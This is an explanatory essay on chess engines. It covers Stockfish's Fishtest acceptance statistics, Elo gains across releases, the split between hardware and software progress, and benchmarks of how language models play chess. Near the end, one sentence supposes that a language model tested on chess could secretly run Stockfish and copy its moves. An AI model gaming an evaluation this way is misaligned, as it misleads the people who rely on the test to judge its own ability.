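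Programs of this kind can learn to solve most of the puzzles they failed. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved 4% of the Penrose set at first, and 96% after playing training games that began from the puzzle positions. When the researchers held back one family of positions and trained the program on the others, it solved only 12% of the ones it hadn't seen. KataGo's defences failed in much the same way, because they fixed particular examples but not the underlying weakness.

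### How far the best engines are from perfect play

Nobody has proved whether perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a White win, a Black win or a draw, but most experts expect a draw. White's small advantage from moving first is rarely enough to win, and strong engines draw most of their games from balanced openings.

Correspondence chess also provides good evidence, though not proof, that White has no winning plan that today's engines could find with days of work. Players have days to think about each move, and the international correspondence federation allows them to use engines. They would probably have found such a plan if it existed, but the great majority of games in the federation's recent world championship finals have been draws. However, opponents who consult the same engines may share the same blind spots, and a player who mainly wants to avoid losing will choose safe lines.

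A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but the result of perfect play is known exactly only for positions with seven or fewer. Volunteers have completed a free tablebase for seven pieces, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

Showing that engines still make mistakes is easier than counting them. Haque and colleagues point out that when an engine plays itself, the results vary. The starting position has only one correct result, so at least one side must have made a mistake in some of those games. Zahavy and colleagues add that the top engines at TCEC keep getting stronger, though Superfinal scores alone can't establish this. They also note that engines still blunder when they have little time to search.

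As engines improve, the rating gap between them in balanced games will shrink even if one stays clearly better. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, and a game has a winner only when exactly one side makes a losing mistake. If engine A makes such a mistake in 20% of its games and engine B in 40%, A wins 32% of the games and loses 12%. It scores 60%, a lead of 70 Elo points. If both engines then cut their mistakes to a tenth, to 2% of games for A and 4% for B, A wins about 4% and loses about 2%, and its lead falls to 7 points. A still makes half as many mistakes as B and wins about twice as many games as it loses.

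A small rating gap doesn't prove that two engines are equally good. The decisive games can help show whether they are, since equal engines should share the wins about evenly. In its 2018 match with Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won nearly all of the decisive games. But even a lopsided share doesn't show how far the better engine is from perfect, because a mistake that neither engine notices leaves the game drawn. Unbalanced openings reveal more of the difference between engines, but this method also has a limit, since two perfect players would tie every game pair.

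### What testers could report besides Elo

The easiest improvement would be to publish wins, draws and losses for every pair of engines next to the ratings. Readers could then look for circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and check whether the order changes when near-copies leave the pool. There are also other ways to rank engines from such results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* borrows methods from voting, and Bertrand and colleagues propose a rating system that predicted the results of real games better than Elo did.

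Testers could report how often an engine makes mistakes in endings alongside its rating. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) did this for people, using tablebases to find errors in positions with up to six pieces from real games. Such positions matter more than the strange ones that make up most of a complete tablebase. Engines should be tested at full strength and with normal thinking time, but without tablebase access. The consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues used would extend the search for errors to positions with more pieces, where nobody knows the right answer.

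The hardest thing to measure is how well an engine does against an opponent trained to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to estimate this in large games. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent trained in that work won 65% of its Go games against a copy of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move. Such a win rate should be reported with the amount of computing the attacker used, because an attacker with enough computing could simply train a stronger player.

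Training the adversary that beat KataGo took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Volunteers can't supply that much computing for every new version of Stockfish, but a laboratory could run such an attack once against each of the leading engines. If the attack failed, the engine might still have a similar weakness that would take more computing to find.

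## What chess engines show about progress in software and hardware

Anyone can still run Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero, against the latest version on the same computer. This makes chess unusually good for tracking progress. The rules haven't changed since programmers wrote the first engines, so a win still means the same thing, and the test never becomes too easy because each new engine has to beat the last one. Experimenters can measure software progress by giving two versions identical processors and equal time, and measure the effect of faster hardware by playing one version against a copy of itself that has less time.

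The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests of computer hardware, uses chess to compare processors. Its 2026 benchmark suite includes *706.stockfish_r*, which uses a program based on Stockfish 15 whose code SPEC will not change. The benchmark measures how long a processor takes to search 11 positions from well-known games to a set depth. It uses only one thread because a search on several threads takes a slightly different path every time.

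Matches stop being informative when one program is far stronger than the other. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6.0, an old version of an engine that was once among the strongest. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was much weaker, but not by how much. The usual remedy is to give the weaker program more time until the match is even.

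### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish's developers have tested their ideas since 2013 with a system called Fishtest. Volunteers install a program that plays the test games on their computers.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the procedure for accepting a change to the engine. The changed version must first pass a test in which each side gets 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, then another with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The maintainers then review the code and may still reject it, especially if it adds a lot of complexity for a small gain.

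The number of games in each test varies because Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after each batch of results and stops once the evidence for one is strong enough.

In a simplified example that counts only game pairs with a winner, the new version would win 50% of pairs if its change is useless and 51% if it is useful. Winning a pair is therefore 0.51/0.50 = 1.02 times as likely if the change is useful as if it is useless, and losing one is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 times as likely. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios, +0.0198 for each win and −0.0202 for each loss.

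The limits depend on the error rates the developers accept. If α is the chance of accepting a useless change and β is the chance of rejecting a useful one, the upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)), according to the formulas in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*. With both chances at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94.

If the new version wins 530 of the first 1,000 pairs and loses 470, the total is 530 × 0.0198 − 470 × 0.0202, or about 1.0, and the test continues. At that rate it would pass after about 2,900 pairs. A harmful change that won 48% of its pairs would fail just as quickly. Testing a change with no effect would take about 13,000 pairs on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 27,000 pairs for every change, so stopping early saves a great deal of computing.

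Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest's real calculation uses all five possible scores of a game pair, from two losses to two wins. Fishtest also checks for volunteers' computers whose results look abnormal. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the two hypotheses in Stockfish's short test are gains of 0 and 2 points, and those in its longer test are gains of 0.5 and 2.5. Developers of weaker engines often use 0 and 10, because they can still find large improvements.

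A useless change has at most about a 1-in-20 chance of passing each of the two tests, and so about a 1-in-400 chance of passing both. The developers try more than 10,000 ideas a year, so up to about 25 useless changes could get through in that time. They set easier limits for changes that simplify the code, because they will accept a tiny loss in strength for a shorter program.

By November 2026, Fishtest had played over 10.3 billion games and used more than 20,900 years of processor time, or about a minute per game. Its activity sometimes rises far above the average. According to the announcement of Stockfish 11, a volunteer named Bojun Guo connected a whole data centre, which helped Fishtest reach a peak of 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute.

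This procedure makes small gains trustworthy, but it selects for changes that help in very fast games on a single thread. Developers can request longer tests for ideas they expect to work better with more time. An idea that helps only in games lasting hours could still fail the tests, and its value could go unnoticed.

### What each release gained

Each release announcement compares the new version with an older one.

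| Release | Date | Compared with | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | 17 | up to 20 | nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The gains add up to 206 points, but this total counts the improvement from version 17.1 twice, because the developers compared version 18 with 17. Counting it once reduces the total to 186. Even that is probably too high, since "up to" suggests that the developers quoted their best result from several tests.

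NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) tested a version from four days before the release of Stockfish 19 against Stockfish 15. After 500 games, the newer version led by 131 points, with a margin of error of 13.

Part of the shortfall comes from how Elo works in one-sided matches. When an opening strongly favours one side, the better engine often wins with that side and draws with the other, scoring 1.5 points out of 2. An engine that did this in every pair would lead by 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or 191 Elo points, however much stronger it was. The September version won 179 of its 250 pairs by this score, won three more by 2–0 and lost five.

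The measured gain also depends on the choice of opponents. Hippke noted that Stockfish's own tests put version 13 ahead of version 3 by 631 points, while CCRL, which tests against many different engines, put the gap at 379.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates every version on the same type of processor, using balanced openings. It rates version 18 higher than version 16 by 38, 20 and 44 points at three time controls, while the gains announced for versions 17 and 18 add up to 92 points. The index also rates version 15.1 nine points below version 15 at one time control, so differences of about ten points may be noise.

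Its figures are more useful over longer periods. The table divides Stockfish's gains since the AlphaZero match into three periods. The time controls give the seconds for the whole game plus the extra seconds per move.

| Versions | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11, with a handwritten evaluation | 126 | 104 | 131 |
| 11 to 12, which introduced NNUE | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| 12 to 18 | 227 | 139 | 135 |
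| Total, November 2016 to January 2026 | 521 | 348 | 356 |

All of these gains came from software, because the processor stayed the same. Switching to a neural evaluation was the largest single step, but it accounts for less than a third of the total gain at each time control. Most of the rest came from thousands of small changes, along with better networks.

Stockfish's search has also become much more selective. In tests reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30, while version 18 examined 8 million. Reaching a given depth no longer means that an engine has examined every line that far, so the drop doesn't make version 18 twenty-six times better. In their FAQ, Stockfish's developers estimate that version 15.1 considered an average of only about 1.5 moves at each step when searching to a depth of 50. They also say that Stockfish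 sometimes misses short checkmates that a simpler search would find.

The same measurements show that Stockfish now depends less on endgame tablebases. In fast games, access to tablebases with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo points for versions 7 through 11, but only 3 for version 15. In a separate test of version 17.1, the tablebases made no measurable difference.

### The same strength in less time

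According to version 17's announcement, people who upgraded from version 14 could also analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. Describing progress as a speedup at similar quality avoids many of the problems with Elo gains.

The developers tested version 17, with 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, against version 14 with six times as long. The two played about equally well. Version 17 scored 7 points higher with unbalanced openings and 5 points lower with a more balanced set. Each match had more than 70,000 games.

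Version 17's advantage was greater in longer games. With 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it beat version 14 playing with eight times as much time, by 46 points with the unbalanced openings and 7 with the others. The developers estimate that version 14 would have needed about 16 times as much time to equal it. They list no match with that large a handicap, so this figure seems to be an extrapolation.

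With equal time in these longer games, version 17 led by 164 Elo points with the unbalanced openings and by only 72 with the balanced ones. The developers therefore also use a measure based on game pairs:

100 × log₁₀(pairs won / pairs lost), with 2–0 results counted twice.

On this count, version 17 had 31,692 wins and 196 losses with the unbalanced openings, which gives 221. With the balanced openings, it had 14,671 wins and 131 losses, which gives 205. These two results are close, whereas the Elo results for the two sets of openings differed by more than a factor of two.

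Stockfish 16 and 19 had similar reported Elo gains, of 50 and 44 points, but their results in game pairs differed more. Version 16 won up to 12 pairs for each one it lost, while version 19 won a little over three. Stockfish may be improving more slowly with each release, but the announcements don't give enough detail about the test conditions to be sure.

### How much came from hardware

Faster computers have made engines stronger, but each doubling of speed now adds less. In Stockfish's tests, a copy given eight times as much time beat one given 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move by 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. In much faster games, eight times as much time added around 390 points, or 130 per doubling. Using eight threads instead of one added about 82% as much strength as using eight times as much time. This matters because much of the recent growth in processing power has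 come from adding cores.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to estimate how much hardware contributed to progress over the whole history of computer chess. Engines had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace concluded that hardware might account for roughly half of this. The estimate was rough because most historical ratings came from programs running on the computers of their time.

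Grace also looked for cases where only the software or only the hardware had changed. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. In 2008, a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average engine gained 120 points.

Grace's data appeared to show almost no progress after a jump in 2008. They would have been a poor basis for a forecast, because Stockfish started using Fishtest in 2013, the year her report came out, and gained about 120 points in the next 12 months.

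*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well newer chess software plays at the speed of old computers. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, played it in 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines, and matched each speed to computers of different years. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor released in 1994. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

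Hippke estimated that the speed figures are off by no more than 50%, which is small compared with a saving of a hundredfold or more. The rating is less certain, because engine ratings are only weakly linked to human ratings. Hippke also gave Stockfish the same amount of memory throughout, although a computer from 1994 would have had much less. Still, the result strongly suggests that IBM needed a supercomputer mainly because nobody yet knew how to write a program like Stockfish 8.

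Leela showed a smaller gain in this kind of test. It needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor, and some of its larger networks might not run on such machines. So the best method on modern hardware would not necessarily have been the best in 1997.

In the 2021 study, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from eight years later. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same period, good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points, which was half of the rating gap between the two versions on CCRL's list but only 30% of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke therefore attributed 30–50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software.

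The calculation also works without Elo. The hardware factor of eight is three doublings and the software factor of 32 is five, so software accounted for five of the eight doublings, or 62%. This falls within Hippke's range. All the games were very fast, though, at 30 seconds or less each, and Stockfish's later tests suggest that newer versions gain more from longer games.

There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between software and hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two experiments. One measures how little computing the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on its original hardware. The other measures how much computing the old engine needs to match the new engine running on modern hardware. The answers can differ greatly because programmers design engines for the computers they have. For example, version 17's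 advantage over version 14 is sixfold in very fast games and about 16-fold in longer ones. The extra advantage comes from new software and more computing together, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary.

Thompson and colleagues reached a somewhat higher estimate for hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They measured computing power directly rather than by spending, and concluded that it accounted for half or more of the improvement in each field. One extra unit of computing had very little effect, but the amount in use had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990, depending on the field. At the lowest rate it doubles about every two years, and at the highest about every nine months.

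Their estimate of hardware's contribution includes computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", whereas Hippke counted every change to the program as software. That difference could explain why their estimate is higher. A cautious reading of all these studies is that software and hardware have each contributed a large share.

### Computing used before the game

Tests on a fixed processor leave out the computing used to develop the engine. Stockfish 18 is stronger than Stockfish 8 on the same machine partly because its developers had far more test games and training data. Some of the apparent progress in software therefore came from hardware that the developers used before the game instead of during it.

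Researchers have measured this trade-off more exactly in simpler games. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones varied the board size and the amount of computing, and found that results on small boards predicted how strong programs would become on larger ones. Jones also found that a program trained with ten times as much computing could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

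Training a program more so that it can search less is attractive when many people will use it, because its makers train it once, while every user's computer has to search on every move. The program must still search at least one position per move.

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros (2022) found a similarly regular pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles. Each doubling of the network's size added about the same number of Elo points, as long as the programs had enough training. Their results implied that the best-known programs of this kind had used networks much smaller than ideal for the amount of computing their makers had used.

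Chess may not follow the same curves as Hex, which can't end in a draw. A stronger Hex program can keep turning its advantage into wins, but in chess, draws shrink the rating gap as both sides approach perfect play. The amount of search that a given amount of training can replace could also be different for Stockfish, whose network has to stay small enough to score millions of positions a second.

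### A record of one task

Chess shows how far software can improve when developers can test their ideas quickly and cheaply, and do so for years. People who want to improve a medical diagnosis or a legal argument can't test their ideas as quickly or cheaply.

Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Rates of progress varied widely even among the measurable problems in the same report. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling, had roughly doubled in speed each year. Programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions had improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions. No one could have predicted either rate from the 50 Elo points a year that chess engines were gaining.

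## Whether strength at chess indicates general ability

A chess engine can only play chess, so getting better at it doesn't make the engine better at anything else. People who treat chess as a sign of progress in AI usually mean that whatever makes a machine good at chess should also make machines good at other things. If so, strong chess programs should have led to abilities in other areas, and the most broadly capable AI systems should play chess well.

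### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems play chess equally well, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

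Developers can make a program skilled by giving it either knowledge or data. IBM's engineers built chess knowledge into Deep Blue. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. If its developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, the program can play as well as they want, but it will have learned almost nothing that it could use in another game.

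Chess skill is much better evidence of general ability in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, memory and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess requires, and researchers assumed that a chess machine would need them too. Chollet replied that although general abilities are enough to learn chess, a program can play it without them by taking shortcuts that people can't.

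His more recent example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

AlphaZero had very little built-in chess knowledge, so by this account its skill came from practice. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, less than half a percent of the 44 million that AlphaZero played in training.

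Chollet's alternative was a set of visual puzzles called ARC, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The latest version of ARC, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that count with a human baseline.

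OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on this test. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the test recorded 62.7% with its standard set-up and 99.9% with a different interface. Scores on a test of learning can therefore depend heavily on the set-up, as the results of a chess match can. This is a problem for Chollet's proposed replacement, but it doesn't make chess ratings a better measure of general ability, because they don't measure learning.

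### What carried over from AlphaZero

Defenders of AlphaZero can answer that it mattered because one learning procedure worked for three games, not because of its rating. Chollet was unimpressed by this in 2019 because, as far as he knew, neither AlphaZero nor its predecessor AlphaGo had found any use outside board games.

DeepMind presented MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, in the same month as Chollet's paper. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, whereas AlphaZero had relied on rules that its programmers supplied. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and also learned to play Atari video games.

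DeepMind later applied the approach to mathematics. AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero and published in 2022, treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. For some matrix sizes, it found methods that need fewer multiplications than any previously known. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's learning algorithm with a language model to make AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

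All these problems have exact rules, and a computer can check the results. DeepMind also had to turn each one into something like a game and train a new system on it. The method therefore worked across a large class of problems, though no single trained program did. Plaat's description of games research as progress from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence" is about right.

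Chess results were a poor guide to which method would be useful outside chess. Since 2020, Stockfish's alpha-beta search has beaten Leela's AlphaZero-style search in nearly every championship, yet DeepMind built its programs for mathematics on AlphaZero.

### How well language models play

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers test the reverse, whether general ability brings strength at chess. They can write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, and their developers mostly don't build them for chess. In August 2025 a Spectator columnist asked why chess skill shouldn't serve as a standardised test for them.

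That month Google's data science platform Kaggle, working with DeepMind, opened Game Arena, where language models play one another. It began with a knockout exhibition on 4–7 August between eight models from six companies and labs. Each match lasted up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points went through, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won. An announcement reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* had warned that models played games "not very well atm!"

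Four games are too few to rank the models, so Kaggle based its main ranking on matches with more games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said there would be more than a hundred games for each pair of models, and Chessdom later reported at least 40. The models received only text, could not use other software, and had nothing to check their moves.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, called this a significant improvement on the previous Gemini generation. But the models play only each other, so their ratings can't show whether any of them plays well, only how they rank.

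In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models play chess against opponents of known strength, starting with a very weak one, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games against it as Black. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did far better than ordinary ones. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the 29 ordinary models. Only o3 at its medium reasoning setting won every game.

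The researchers then matched four of the better models with Dragon, a version of the Komodo engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level is equivalent to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds about 125 points. The highest-rated model was o3 at its low setting, at 758, roughly equal to Dragon's fifth level. The average Chess.com user was rated 611 in November 2025. The models tested were from the first half of 2025, and the team didn't test o3 at higher settings against Dragon.

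*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, tests models on individual positions instead of whole games. It has 100 new positions in which Stockfish found a single best move. When it came out in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, and two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. A player rated 2265 solved only 50%, so 20 puzzles give a very rough measure of skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI re-ran every model it could under an improved procedure and got broadly similar scores.

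The most recent ratings come from *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary by Anthropic's Claude of an online ranking. The best model was rated 1149, and the newest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was rated 1100. Both ratings are higher than o3's 758, which may reflect improvement, but o3 was rated in a different pool, so the gap has no clear meaning.

### Chess compared with mathematics and software

The same models were doing far better in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1, which is older than o3, solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which a score of 10 usually puts a student in the top 5%. On the programming site Codeforces, it was rated higher than 89% of competitors. Kolasani and colleagues cite these results to show how far the models' chess lagged behind.

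The gap between language models' programming and chess abilities remained in mid-2026. In June, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source software projects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.6%, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). ChessBench rated both models, so neither can have had a chess rating above 1149 a month later.

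OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The July chess ratings predate the model, so they don't show whether it plays as badly as earlier models did.

Kolasani and colleagues also checked whether models that were better at chess were better at programming. They found a correlation of 0.686 between chess ratings and scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

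This correlation is weak evidence. Its p-value, 0.0888, implies only seven pairs of scores. The paper had rated just four models, so some of those pairs must come from the same model at different reasoning settings. With seven independent pairs, the 95% range for the correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.95. The result fits the idea that more reasoning helps with both chess and programming, but it can't show that a model's chess rating predicts its programming ability.

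Even ability in mathematics and ability in software engineering don't always rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Chess is a much more extreme case of the same unevenness.

### What a chess test of a language model measures

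The outcome of a match between engines depends mainly on search and evaluation, because both programs store the exact position and use ordinary code to list the legal moves. A language model has to work out the position and the legal moves from text, and it can lose early by getting either wrong, however good its chess is otherwise.

Against the random mover, the ordinary models lost an average of 71.9% of their games by breaking the instructions, for instance by giving replies that the testing software couldn't read, and only 2.8% by checkmate. Across a larger set of 76 models, 38% of the errors were illegal moves and the rest were invalid replies.

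Kolasani and colleagues separated chess skill from the ability to follow instructions. Some models, such as DeepSeek R1, chose good moves but often broke the required format. The researchers had these models suggest moves to GPT-4.1-mini, which was weaker at reasoning but followed instructions reliably, and GPT-4.1-mini gave the final reply. Every game finished normally, and the win rate rose well above what the stronger models had managed alone.

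Scores also depend on the help that testers provide. In the standard version of the test, a model could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves before moving. The researchers varied this help for two models at their low reasoning settings. The table gives scores against the random mover as percentages, with a draw counting as half a win. FEN is a notation that describes a position in one line of text.

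| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board and legal moves in every prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board in FEN, legal moves on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

With only 30 games per score, a difference of ten points could be due to chance. But o4-mini gained more than 20 points when it no longer had to ask for information, although neither the opponent nor the rules of chess had changed. Taking away the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score much more than o4-mini's, so a test without the list would make the gap between them look larger.

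Some tests also require a model to keep track of the position. *ChessQA* (2025) describes one that gives a model a list of moves and asks for the resulting board. Models tend to fail at this as games get longer. A person would find it hard too, since it amounts to playing blindfold. ChessArena tests a more basic skill by showing a model a position and asking it to name the piece on one square and list all that piece's legal moves.

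The ChessBench summary argues that language models play badly mainly because they lose track of the pieces. In its test, 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the model received a list of the legal moves. This suggests that the model had trouble working out which moves were legal. But losing track of the pieces can't explain why it still failed 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list. The summary's claim about frontier models in general is also too broad, given how well o4-mini did without a list.

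Legal-move rates are hard to compare between tests. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* counts a reply as illegal if it contains no readable move, while Kolasani and colleagues count such replies separately.

Language models have also trained on huge numbers of recorded games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750, nearly 1,000 points above the rating o3, a far more capable model, received two years later. The two ratings involved different opponents, scales and tasks. Kolasani and colleagues note that some of the early successes came from asking models to continue a written game record, which closely resembles their training text. Kolasani and colleagues' own test gives a model only the current position.

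In the same paper, one small language model reached a rating of about 2000 with White but only 1301 overall, because a strong engine had played White in all its training games. Epoch AI guards against memorised openings by making the first six moves of each game at random.

A language model gets the most help when part of an engine is built into it. In October 2026, three Princeton researchers released Queen, a language model rated 2697 that also explains its moves. Inside it, a network from Leela processes the board and passes its output to a small language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the Leela network was rated 2987 by itself, while the language model without it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The 514 is only rough, because a player who loses every game has no well-defined Elo rating, but nearly all of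 Queen's chess strength clearly came from Leela.

### Why a small engine can still win

Chess engines examine positions far faster than language models do. Epoch AI lets a model write up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) for each puzzle. Even if a model needed only 20 tokens per position, it could consider at most 50,000 positions. Stockfish 8 searched more than that in a thousandth of a second.

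Kelly writes that language models instead use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, as people do, and points out that their written reasoning mentions ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. This is weak evidence about how they choose moves, since a model can use the vocabulary of chess books without using those ideas to choose its moves. A good sense of which moves to consider also helps much less if the model misplaces a piece.

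The same thing happens in other games. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, whose sequel some researchers proposed as a successor to chess. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs, which specialists had refined for far longer than an hour.

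These results count against the strong claim that whatever makes language models good at mathematics and programming will automatically make them good at any reasoning task, though they don't show that Stockfish is more intelligent than a language model. By Chollet's own argument, a system with general abilities should be able to learn chess, but the models in these tests didn't get much chance to learn. A person with a rating of 1149 has usually played many games and remembered some of the mistakes, while Kolasani and colleagues gave each model every move as a fresh problem.

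There is good evidence that language models are held back at chess by a lack of chess training, not by their basic design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that a Llama model, a standard type of language model, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. In Chollet's terms, its developers "bought" the skill with chess training. A general-purpose model's low rating may mean only that nobody has trained it to play chess well.

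A model that can run software can also write an engine, or start Stockfish and copy its moves. This would be cheating in a test of what the model can work out by itself, but a sensible solution for someone who only needs the best move.

Chollet's definition suggests a more informative chess test. A model could play a hundred games against opponents of fixed strength, keeping notes as it went, and testers could compare its results in the first ten games with those in the last ten. The model's final rating would matter less than how quickly the model reached it. Epoch AI already runs a similar test with a different board game. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays.
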